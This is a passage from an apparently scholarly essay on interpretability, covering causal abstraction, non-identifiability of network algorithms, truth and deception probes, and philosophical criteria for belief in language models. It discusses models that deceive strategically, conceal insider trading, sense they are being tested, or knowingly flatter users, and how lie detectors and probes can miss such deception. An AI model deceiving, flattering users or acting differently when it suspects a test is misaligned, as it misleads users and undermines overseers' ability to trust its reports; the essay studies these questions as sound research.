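These programmes differ mainly over which research will produce useful results, and when. They do not correspond neatly to realism and instrumentalism. DeepMind's team talks freely about discovering what models represent, and says it cannot rule out that more ambitious work would succeed. An instrumentalist could support full reverse engineering on the grounds that a complete account would predict the most.

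The lack of a stopping rule is a weakness of the ambitious programme, because its supporters can answer every disappointing result by asking for larger dictionaries or more time. The pragmatic programme's rule can instead stop work too early, since two weeks may be too short to discover that a familiar concept was the wrong one to look for.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, argues that researchers who try to judge interpretability work both by how well it helps them understand a model and by how much it improves some chosen measure will end up judging it only by the measure. The post's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into readable text. Anthropic warns that the translation may describe structure the activation does not contain, so a fluent report that the model suspects a test could be made up.

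DeepMind's team gives a partial answer by arguing that a proxy task can measure understanding directly. In one exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. A false account of the model would usually fail such a test, however readable it was. The test works only when someone knows the right answer.

### Whether success on a proxy needs the right mechanism

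Joshi and colleagues argue that the pragmatic programme depends on identifiability, which it tries to avoid. Success on a proxy is informative about the real goal only if it rules out explanations of the model that would also produce success on the proxy but then fail on the goal. Ruling out those explanations is a matter of identifiability. They give the example of autoencoder-based probes, which failed on unfamiliar data because the training data did not determine which features would carry over.

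This diagnosis is plausible, but it isn't a reason to prefer methods that search for the underlying concepts over methods that don't. The ordinary probes in DeepMind's comparison had no guarantee of identifiability either, and they generally did at least as well. The team also used the pragmatic method, running a proxy task on unfamiliar data, to discover the problem, which is the failure that the method's critics warn about.

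People can also use something reliably without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained its mechanism in 1971. They could rely on it because they had already tried it on many similar patients. For the same reason, people can rely on a steering vector that has worked on many kinds of prompt when they use it on similar prompts, even if nobody knows which concept it corresponds to.

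The argument is much stronger when the next case may not resemble those already tested. Google DeepMind gives an example in its warnings about proxies. A lie detector might catch only explicit admissions in the model's reasoning, such as the thought that it should lie now. It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically without them, and more testing on the same benchmark would not help.

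To fix this, researchers have to think of the rival explanation and build a test for which the two explanations predict different results, such as lies without any admission. They can do this without a unique decomposition of the network. The Sonnet 4.5 result needs the same kind of test. Subtracting the vector might have revealed how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect it is being tested, or it might have disrupted the model and caused the misbehaviour. Researchers can compare the effect with that of subtracting other vectors of the same size, and check whether the model's behaviour changes on tasks where suspicion of a test should make no difference. Knowing something about the mechanism helps here mostly by suggesting which rival explanations to test.

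A claim that something is absent needs more evidence. Developers can support a claim that a detector catches certain kinds of lie by testing it on those kinds. But to claim that a model has no feature for deceiving people, they need grounds for thinking that their search would have found one, wherever it was and however rarely it was active. Dictionaries that share fewer than half of their features cannot provide those grounds, and neither can good results on a proxy.

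## When several algorithms describe the same network

Even a complete list of a network's features would not show how the network uses them. Suppose a model denies a true statement. It may work out that the statement is true and then deny it, or it may say what the user would like to hear without working out whether the statement is true. The answers can be the same, but only the first procedure fits the usual idea of a lie. Researchers therefore want to know which algorithm a network runs. An algorithm here is a series of steps that each compute one variable from earlier ones.

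Causal abstraction is the most developed test of whether a network implements a given algorithm. An algorithm passes if, under some mapping between its variables and the network's internal states, it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the network. Several algorithms often pass, though a realist would like exactly one to, and the number depends on which mappings the researchers allow.

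### Exchanging one variable between two runs

Researchers usually use an *interchange intervention*. They run the network on two inputs, the *base* and the *source*. They then run the base again, but replace the part of the activations that supposedly holds a certain variable with the same part from the source run. They make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare its output with the network's.

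Two different algorithms can compute exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. Algorithm 1 computes *P* = (A or B) and *Q* = (A and B), then outputs (*P* and not *Q*). Algorithm 2 computes *R* = (A and not B) and *S* = (B and not A), then outputs (*R* or *S*).

| A, B | *P* | *Q* | *R* | *S* | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
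| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These algorithms give the same output for every input, so their inputs and outputs can't distinguish them. But exchanging the first variable gives different results when the base is (0, 0) and the source is (0, 1). Under Algorithm 1, *P* becomes 1 while *Q* stays 0, so the output is 1. Under Algorithm 2, *R* is 0 in both runs, so the output stays 0.

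*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of exchanges for which the edited network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Four inputs give 16 pairs of base and source. If a unit holds *R* and researchers mistake it for *P*, the network matches Algorithm 1 on 10 of the 16, or 62.5%. For tasks with many inputs, researchers estimate this accuracy from a random sample of pairs.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general requirement as

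τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*))

where *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm and *i* is an edit to the network. The function ω translates that edit into an edit to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. Editing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the edit and running the algorithm. In the strict version, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, and no neuron belongs to two groups.

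Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers usually change coordinates first, using a function called an *alignment map*. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the map in *distributed alignment search* as an orthogonal matrix, which in effect rotates the activation space. The variable is assigned a few of the rotated axes. The search adjusts the matrix until exchanges along those axes match the algorithm as well as possible, so it looks for the coordinates most favourable to the hypothesis being tested.

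### How a change of coordinates removes the difference

A network with three hidden units is enough to show what coordinates can do. For inputs *a* and *b*, let

*r* = max(0, *a* − *b*)
*s* = max(0, *b* − *a*)
*t* = 0.001 × max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)

and let the output be 1 if *r* + *s* is more than 0.5. When the inputs are 0 or 1, *r* and *s* are exactly *R* and *S*, so the network runs Algorithm 2. The unit *t* is 0.001 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, and the output does not depend on it.

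Now describe the same activations with new coordinates:

*p* = *r* + *s* + 1000*t*
*q* = 1000*t*

and keep *r* as the third. On every input, *p* equals A or B and *q* equals A and B. Since *r* + *s* = *p* − *q*, the output is 1 exactly when *p* is 1 and *q* is 0. Every exchange of *p*, of *q* or of both gives the output that Algorithm 1 predicts. Algorithm 1 scores 100% in the new coordinates, and Algorithm 2 scores 100% in the old ones.

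For example, let the base be (0, 0) and the source (1, 1). The units *r* and *s* are 0 in both runs, and only *t* differs, by 0.001. Copying *p* from the source makes *p* = 1 while *q* and *r* stay at 0, and the only activations with those coordinates have *s* = 1. The output becomes 1, as Algorithm 1 predicts, but *s* now has a value it had in neither run. The map has turned a difference of 0.001 in *t*, which is unused, into a change of 1 in *s*, which controls the output.

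It is hard to say what is wrong with the second description, because each description can be translated into the other and both give the right output for these edits. They differ over which edits count as changing one variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is represented. A realist can answer that *t* is a separate part with its own weights. If *t* held *Q*, disabling it should remove *Q* and leave *P* intact, and the network should then output 1 for (1, 1), but it still outputs 0. This reply assumes that individual units are the network's real parts, which many researchers doubt for large models.

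### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that such redescriptions are available very generally if the alignment map can be any one-to-one function. Their theorem applies under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
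- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm, so that each variable can have a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Any algorithm for the task then has a map under which it correctly predicts the result of every interchange intervention on the network. The abstract's claim that "any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm" is a little broader than the theorem, which requires the algorithm to compute the same function as the network.

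The proof amounts to building a lookup table. Each input produces different activations in each layer, so a map can identify the input from them, compute the value of the algorithm's variable, and put that value in one coordinate. It keeps the information that identifies the input in a spare coordinate. When someone exchanges the variable's value for another, the map returns activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. In the exclusive-or network, *t* provides the identifying information. Without it, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) would give identical activations, and no map could recover *P*.

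Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are reasonable for real models. They prove, for example, that a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives different inputs different activations, provided the numbers have unlimited precision. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a map that has to magnify differences in the twentieth decimal place would not work on one.

Their experiments show that training can often find such maps anyway. They used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm's one inner variable recorded whether the giver was named first or second. The alignment map was a neural network that could be run backwards. It reached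 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. For the largest model, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

The maps did not always work. On a simpler task, which asked whether two pairs of vectors had the same relation (equal or unequal), small random networks reached over 80% for one algorithm. But another algorithm, which copied the first vector and did everything else in one step, scored about 50% with every kind of map, even on trained networks. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but it may not be learnable from a limited number of examples.

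### Counting the rivals

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or. They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute the function perfectly when everything else is removed. They found 85, with an average of 535.8 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

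When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, up to about four gates, perhaps because it left fewer neurons idle. A language model is far larger but also does far more, so it is hard to predict how many interpretations it would have.

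Many of these rivals differ less than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another exclusive-or network. Some differ only in the threshold that separates 0 from 1 for a neuron, so that the same neuron computes "implies" with a threshold of 0.151 and "not" with a threshold of 0.397. Others differ only in cases that never arise. For example, one neuron in the second layer takes its input from two earlier neurons, *X* and *Y*. *X* is true when the network's inputs are not both 1, and *Y* is true when neither is 1. The second-layer neuron can be interpreted as "not *X*" or as "neither *X* nor *Y*". These interpretations differ only if *X* is false and *Y* is true, which would require both inputs to be 1 and both to be 0. An intervention could force that combination and distinguish the two interpretations, but the criterion for interpreting circuits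 covers only normal runs.

Interchange interventions narrowed the candidates much further on the same network. The circuit search produced 114,230 interpretations, but of 56 formulas for exclusive-or, only four had a perfect placement. All four compute "A or B" and "A and B", or their negations, so they are variants of Algorithm 1. Each had at least two placements. The evidence for this network therefore nearly determines the algorithm, but not where it runs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that there can be more than one map between a given network and algorithm.

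Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Physicists translate freely between the two and rarely ask which is true. That attitude suits formulas that differ by a double negation, but it suits Algorithms 1 and 2 less well because exchanging the same physical unit gives different results depending on which algorithm the network runs.

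A restriction on the mappings limited the rivals here. The mappings had to assign each variable to whole neurons and could not mix neurons the way the new coordinates *p* and *q* do.

### Rocks, walls and lookup tables

Philosophers discussed this problem long before language models existed. In 1967 Hilary Putnam proposed, roughly, that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping takes its states to the computation's states and the transitions match. In 1988 he argued that every ordinary open system then implements every finite automaton. A rock, for example, is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so someone can label its state at each second with the state the automaton would be in at that step. John Searle similarly said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor. If they are right, we learn nothing about a brain or a network from the fact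 that it implements some algorithm.

David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that fitting labels to a rock's actual history is not enough to show that it implements a program. Implementation has to support counterfactuals, meaning that if the rock had been in a different labelled state, or had received a different input, it would have gone into the state the program requires. Labelling a rock afterwards gives no reason to expect this. Chalmers also required the system to divide into parts whose causal relations match those between the parts of the program.

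The first of these requirements rules out less for networks than for rocks, because interchange interventions test counterfactuals and the maps in the theorem pass all of these tests. The two arguments also work in much the same way, using distinct states to build a lookup table. Putnam assumes that the rock's states never repeat, and Sutter and colleagues assume that the network's activations never coincide.

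The argument therefore depends on Chalmers's second requirement. An unrestricted alignment map can divide a network into parts in any way, so researchers need a way to decide which divisions are acceptable. Geiger and colleagues agree that this is the question, and think the best approach is through generalisation and prediction. A realist needs the answer to depend on the network, because if it depends only on what researchers find convenient, so does the claim that the network runs Algorithm 2.

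### Linear maps

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. One reason is that each layer starts with weighted sums, so if a linear map can isolate a variable, the next layer can use that variable directly. The next layer may be unable to use a variable that only an eight-layer map can find.

Sutter and colleagues have some evidence that restricting the maps to linear ones helps identify the right algorithm. They trained small networks to test whether one pair of vectors matched and at least one of two other pairs also did. This task has two natural algorithms, because "*y* and (*x* or *z*)" is equivalent to "(*x* and *y*) or (*y* and *z*)". They trained some networks to follow the first and others to follow the second, so they knew which algorithm was right for each network. In the layer where the variables were supposed to be, linear maps scored about 100% for the right algorithm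 and only about 75% or 65% for the wrong one. With flexible maps, the difference almost disappeared.

This is an easy test, however, because the training put each variable in its own set of neurons, where a linear map was bound to find it. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. GPT-2 represents weekdays in a circle, for example, and Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that language models represent numbers on a helix. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may reject the algorithm that a network really uses, but if they allow any map, they can confirm almost any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma* and advise researchers to decide case by case which maps to allow.

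Linear maps can also be too permissive, since the map that made Algorithm 1 fit the exclusive-or network was linear. A rotation would not have worked there, because it preserves distances. Two activations that are 0.001 apart remain 0.001 apart after any rotation, so copying part of one into the other cannot move *s* from 0 to 1. But if *t* were 1 instead of 0.001 when both inputs are 1, a rotation could also give Algorithm 1 a perfect score.

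*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Aleksandar Makelov et al., 2023) describes a version of this problem. Researchers often swap activations between inputs along one direction and take a change in output as a sign that the direction carries the feature. Suppose the direction is a mixture of two others, one that varies with the feature but has no effect on the output, and a dormant one that hardly varies on ordinary inputs but would change the output if pushed far enough. When researchers swap activations along the mixture, the first direction determines how far the dormant one is pushed, and the output changes as if they had found the feature. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including Makelov's co-author Atticus Geiger, replied that an explanation found in this way still lets people predict and manipulate the network.

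Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that the second direction need not be dormant. They imagine an English language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, then add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no effect on the rest of the model. A direction halfway between this neuron and the one for number links gender to number. Swapping activations along this direction between a sentence about a man and one about a woman could switch the verb between "is" and "are", even though gender does not affect the verb without this intervention. They also report finding such *parasite features* in trained models, for agreement and for two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

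The dispute between Makelov's group and Wu's is close to the one between realists and instrumentalists. Someone can use the direction to control the model's verbs, but it does not explain why the model wrote "are" on a particular occasion, because the gender neuron did not affect that output. The two parts of the direction can be tested separately. Exchanging *t* alone in the exclusive-or network changes no output, and neither does exchanging the gender neuron's value alone. In a real model, researchers first have to work out how to separate the parts.

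### Simplicity

Another proposal is to choose the simplest algorithm that fits, but which one is simplest depends on what counts as a gate. If "and not" is a single gate, Algorithms 1 and 2 both have three gates. If "not" is a gate of its own, Algorithm 1 has four and Algorithm 2 has five, so the proposal selects Algorithm 1 even for the network that plainly runs Algorithm 2. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their networks, and they ask why an entirely different explanation should be rejected because it needs one more node.

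Counting the complexity of the map as well is more informative. A lookup table needs an entry for every input, so a short algorithm that uses one as its map is, in total, no shorter than the data it describes, and by Dennett's criterion it does not capture a pattern. For the exclusive-or network, Algorithm 2 needs no change of coordinates and Algorithm 1 needs two extra equations, so this measure correctly favors Algorithm 2, but only slightly.

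Researchers can also measure how complicated a map has to be. In the largest Pythia model, only deeper maps reached perfect accuracy early in training, but maps with one or two layers did so later. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores followed the model's own performance. These results describe what training did to the network, but how much extra complexity a few points of accuracy are worth is a matter of preference. Researchers had the same argument about probes, and Sutter and colleagues point out that they never settled it.

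### New inputs

Testing a map on new inputs is the restriction that depends least on researchers' taste, since they choose only which inputs to hold back. In the main experiment with names, the training and test sets shared many names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely different names, they could no longer align the random model with the algorithm, even with a complex map. The map had apparently relied on the particular names it was trained on. For the trained model, the complex map still scored 100% and the linear map did reasonably well.

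This matters to instrumentalists as much as to realists. In their paper on dead salmon, Méloux and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as a form of scientific realism in which researchers look for the one true algorithm. They side with pragmatists instead, and treat an explanation as a simplified stand-in that should help people predict, manipulate and control the network. A map that fails on unfamiliar names is a poor stand-in by that standard, whether or not there is a true algorithm.

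Testing on new inputs is better for detecting that a network has learned nothing than for choosing between algorithms when it has learned something. In the experiment where the right algorithm was known, Sutter and colleagues also tested on new examples, and the flexible maps still fitted the wrong algorithm almost perfectly. The new examples were too similar to the original ones to reveal the problem. Exclusive-or has only four inputs, so a researcher can't hold one back for testing without leaving out a quarter of the function. New inputs wouldn't expose a parasite either, since the gender neuron would also respond correctly to nouns that weren't used in the search.

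Suppose researchers study the model that denies a true statement. They fit a linear map to its denials about cities, with one variable for whether the statement is true and another for whether to deny it. If swapping the first variable still has the predicted effect on denials about chemistry, the map is probably not a lookup table. The researchers would still have to rule out that the map has combined a record of the truth that the model doesn't use with a separate direction that makes it say no. They could test this by swapping only the part of the activations that varies with truth and checking whether the answers still change.

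## When an internal representation counts as a belief

Suppose the swapping experiments show that changing the part of a model's activations that varies with truth changes its denials about chemistry as well as cities. The model then has a state that carries information about truth and affects what it says. But a defence lawyer presumably has a state that represents her client as innocent and affects what she says in court, whether or not she believes the client is innocent. To call the model's state a belief, researchers have to show that it does more of what beliefs do, and philosophers disagree about what beliefs do.

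### Four standards for a belief-like state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose that a belief-like state should meet standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each of which comes in degrees. They think it would not be very helpful to say that a model has beliefs if nothing in it meets these standards reasonably well.

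Researchers look inside a language model for beliefs because the usual ways of finding out what people believe do not work on it. Economists, for example, can pay people for forecasts. Someone who announces that rain has probability *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it rains and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. Her expected payment is highest when *x* equals her real degree of belief, so she has a financial reason to be honest. A language model cannot receive the money and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein add that models do little except produce text, which was truer when they wrote than it is now that models run code and send emails. But researchers can read and edit a model's activations far more precisely than they can anything in a brain.

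*Accuracy* means that the state reads "true" for truths and "false" for falsehoods, at least on questions the model should be able to answer. If a model has beliefs, the true ones should explain part of its success. Davidson's interpreter starts in a similar way, by assuming that a foreign speaker is right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining. Researchers can measure accuracy only on statements whose truth is settled, which rules out claims like "most people won't benefit from taking multi-vitamins", even though a model's opinion on such claims would be more interesting. On settled statements, truth also tends to coincide with other properties, such as being easy to verify online.

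*Coherence* means that the readings are consistent with each other. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading, and a statement and its negation should get opposite readings. The method should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

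*Uniformity* means that one way of reading the state works for every topic. If a direction marks truth for statements about cities but falsehood for statements about numbers, the state is not uniform, even though a separate probe for each topic would work. Researchers can test for uniformity by fitting a probe on some topics and trying it on others.

*Use* means that the model relies on the state as one relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who has to go out in the rain and could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using the state. True beliefs should help a model achieve any goal, even deceiving people. But nobody knows a large model's overall algorithm, so it is hard to say in advance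 what proper use would look like in every task.

Uniformity differs from the other standards because it depends partly on the researchers. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic, since people would find it hard to read a state scattered over many directions, and they accept that what counts as uniform will change as methods improve. A realist will object that a model does not acquire beliefs when somebody builds a better probe. Herrmann and Levinstein partly answer this by allowing that a model which tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in *some* sense, though no single belief-like representation. It seems better to separate the question of whether a state is a belief from the question of whether researchers can read it, since a state could work exactly like a belief and still be useless to anyone building a lie detector.

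### The search for a truth direction

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". They judged the probes by accuracy alone. Their statements contained no negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann added some, such as "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to roughly chance (between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method). The probes still failed after some training on other negated sentences.

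Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to use coherence instead, which requires no labels. Their probe gives a statement the probability *p*₊ and its negation the probability *p*₋, and training minimises

(*p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. But other properties besides truth also belong to exactly one statement in each pair, or nearly so, such as being believed by most Westerners. When Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues added irrelevant words to the prompts, the method often found a direction for those words. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough to identify belief.

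Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used a simpler probe, in *The Geometry of Truth*. They took the average activation for true statements and subtracted the average for false ones:

**w** = **m**(true) − **m**(false)

In larger models this direction carried over better between kinds of statements, although the directions for plain and negated statements about cities could still differ. Editing a model's activations along **w** while asking it whether a statement was true tended to flip its answer.

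Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained much of the trouble with negation in 2024. Let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *n* be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. They found that activations approximately follow

**a** = **m** + *t***g** + *tn***q**

where **m** is the average for the topic, **g** is a general truth direction and **q** is a second direction whose sign depends on negation. A probe trained only on plain statements learns the direction **g** + **q**. Suppose **g** and **q** are perpendicular. On negated statements, where the truth-dependent part of the activation is *t*(**g** − **q**), the probe's score varies with

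*t*(‖**g**‖² − ‖**q**‖²)

If the two directions have the same length, this is zero, and the probe does no better than guessing. If **q** is longer, the probe gets negated statements backwards. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements cancels **q** and leaves **g**, which is why adding negations to the training data helps.

The algebra suggests an interpretation of the second direction, **q**. The product *tn* is 1 exactly when the statement is true with any "not" removed, so "Penguins can fly" and "Penguins cannot fly" get the same value on **q**. The model may work out whether the plain claim is true and then apply the negation. Marks and Tegmark found that more complex statements needed probes at later layers, which would fit this. If the model does work this way, it could have two directions and still have a single belief about whether penguins can fly.

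More recent studies have found better generalisation. Yuntai Bao and colleagues (2025) found that consistent truth directions were more common in more capable models, and that probes trained on simple statements could generalise to logical combinations and question answering. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) tested linear probes for deception on Llama 3.3 70B. When set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests, including some in which the model concealed insider trading. They still considered this insufficient as a defence. Such a probe may also detect the intention to mislead, or just the way deceptive text is written, rather than what the model takes to be true.

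The evidence on use is weaker. If changing an internal direction flips a model's answer to "is this statement true?", the model uses that direction to label statements. A belief about umbrellas should also affect what the model tells someone to take out in the rain. Friedman and Duede (2026) write in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that Goldstein and Levinstein regard the recent evidence as unclear on this standard.

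Changes over time also make it harder to decide whether a representation is a belief. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent a piece of information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual at the end, or the reverse. This happened to information the conversation was about, while the representations of generic facts mostly stayed the same. Steering along the same direction also had very different effects at different points in the conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein had left open whether belief requires stability over time. On the usual Bayesian view, someone who learns *E* should replace each probability *P*(*A*) with *P*(*A* | *E*), so a large change is rational if the conversation supplied evidence. If a representation flipped because the user changed the subject to science fiction,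 it would be much harder to describe as a belief.

### One disagreement between a probe and an answer

The theories of belief differ on cases where the evidence is mixed. For example, a model in a physics quiz correctly answers that the saying "lightning never strikes the same place twice" is false. When a user mentions that his grandfather swore by the saying and asks for confirmation, the model answers that it is true. A well-tested probe of the model's internal representations outputs "false" both times.

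Representationalists hold that if an internal state represents the saying as false and plays the causal role of belief while the model reassures the user, the model believes the saying is false and is telling him otherwise. Interpretationists choose the attribution that makes most sense of everything the model does. "It knows better but wants to please" is a good candidate because it explains both the quiz answers and the reassurance.

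*Dispositionalists*, such as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, hold that believing something means being disposed to act, speak and react in the ways typical of someone who believes it. They can check these dispositions directly, whereas interpretationists must find the most rational story about the whole system. They can also make allowances when fear or politeness keeps someone from acting as a believer typically would, and can report that someone has only some of the dispositions. Schwitzgebel thinks people are often in this mixed state. Someone who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent but is always surprised when a black student makes a clever remark neither clearly believes it nor clearly fails to. On his version, some of the relevant dispositions are to have certain feelings or experiences, and it is unclear whether a language model has feelings or experiences at all.

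The theories disagree about a case in which the user then says that lightning hit his barn last year and asks whether he still needs a lightning rod.

| What researchers find | Representationalism | Interpretationism | Dispositionalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recommends the rod, and editing the state changes that advice | It believes the saying is false | It believes the saying is false and wants to please | It mostly disbelieves the saying, with an exception for what it tells believers |
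| The model says he no longer needs one, and the state affects only how warmly it agrees with him | The answer depends on whether so small a role is enough for belief | "It is pleasing him" and "he changed its mind" may predict equally well | It is in between, and no further fact decides the matter |
| The model recommends the rod, but erasing the state changes nothing | This state is not the belief, though another may be | It believes the saying is false | It mostly disbelieves the saying |

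If the model recommends the rod and its internal state drives that advice, anyone can call the reassurance insincere. The case is hardest when the advice also follows the user's view. A representationalist thinks the question is still open and would look for other tasks that depend on the state. A dispositionalist would see that search as a way to find more dispositions. They could run identical experiments and disagree only about how to describe mixed results.

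The third finding is more of a problem for people who build detectors. The model behaves as if it knows about lightning, and the probe's reading is correct, but the state it reads is a by-product that nothing in the model depends on. The probe may therefore stop being accurate after the next round of training.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes a common argument against attributing any beliefs to language models, which it calls the robustness strategy. Proponents show that some apparently intelligent behaviour breaks down in other settings, and infer that it never justified attributing a mind to the model. The argument works when the behaviour breaks down almost everywhere, but it is weaker when a model's errors follow the user's opinion so regularly that the simplest explanation of them includes what the model knows.

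### Logging what a system thinks

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher of mind David Chalmers argues that lists of active concepts cannot answer the questions people most want to ask about AI systems. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a model, it might be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. The attitude matters too, since a model that represents *members of this group are often denied loans* might believe it or have it as a goal. Chalmers calls the project of recovering attitudes to propositions *propositional interpretability*.

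His proposed goal is a *thought log*, a running list of a system's most important attitudes. Part of a chess program's log might read: the goal is to win; the system judges with credence 0.8 that it will win if it moves its queen to f8; it adopts that move as a goal; it makes the move. A fuller log would also give the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it. The list could not include everything, since a system that believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*. One way to shorten it is to record only *occurrent* attitudes, those active at the moment, and leave out standing beliefs, like a sleeping person's belief about the capital of France. In a network, occurrent attitudes would be in the activations and standing beliefs would be in the weights.

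Philosophers have imagined interpreters who work out a person's beliefs from other facts about them. Davidson's interpreter used only behaviour. In 1974 David Lewis gave his interpreter all the physical facts about a man called Karl and asked how to get from those to Karl's beliefs and desires. Nobody can collect all those facts about a person. Researchers already have most of the equivalent facts about a network, but they lack a theory for deriving beliefs and desires from them.

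Chalmers reviews four existing methods. *Causal tracing* locates the activations that matter for a particular fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", corrupted its activations for the tower, and then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought back "Paris". They also edited the model so that its output placed the tower in Rome and included advice to fly there. But the edited model did not output "the Eiffel Tower" when prompted about a tower in Rome, so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief. The method also handles only one fact at a time and does not cover goals or probabilities.

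Researchers have to specify what a probe should look for, and to train it they need to know which propositions are true. Jiahai Feng and colleagues reduced the first problem by building propositions out of parts. One probe identifies names, another identifies countries, and a third detects which name and country belong together, so that the output is a proposition such as *Greg lives in Italy*. The method still covers only the types of name and relation that the researchers have provided for.

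Sparse autoencoders produce an open-ended list, but mostly of concepts rather than propositions. It is also not clear that the model is using every concept that a feature is labelled with. A feature for sycophancy might be active because the model is being sycophantic, not because it is using the concept of sycophancy, just as a person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery. Chains of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, already come in sentences and sometimes include goals and probabilities. But they can be wrong about why a model gave its answer and leave out attitudes that mattered. In a system that doesn't reason this way, a written chain would play no part in producing the answer.

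Chalmers avoids some objections by not requiring a system to have a mind. He thinks a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, and he calls such states *generalized propositional attitudes*. This broad definition makes his project easier to begin, but it also makes a log of a system's attitudes easier to misread. A safety team would want to know whether an entry such as "judges: the saying is false" records a state with all the roles of belief or one about as simple as the thermostat's.

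### Believing something and going along with it

Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede raise this problem in their May 2026 draft. They borrow the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and *accepting* it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A builder may not believe that every cost will come in at the top of its range, but still plan as if it will because running out of money halfway would be a disaster. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptances change with what is at stake.

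A proposition that a person accepts without believing it can meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. It may be true, it has to fit fairly well with other things the person accepts, it can concern any subject, and it guides action. Friedman and Duede therefore think that a successful truth probe does not establish that the model believes anything. They have a related worry about *fragmented* beliefs, which a person can retrieve in one setting but not in another. A probe fitted on a list of statements would not show in which settings a belief can be retrieved.

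They propose instead to start with behaviour and observe it across many contexts. They treat language models as conversational agents, and suggest varying the training or system instructions, the type of prompt, the tools available and how much of the earlier conversation the model can see. They compare this with the study of electric fish. Researchers had mapped how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body, but learned only by observing the fish catch prey that those signals were mainly communication and that prey produced more localised ones. Researchers looked for and found the mechanism that filters localised signals only after this discovery.

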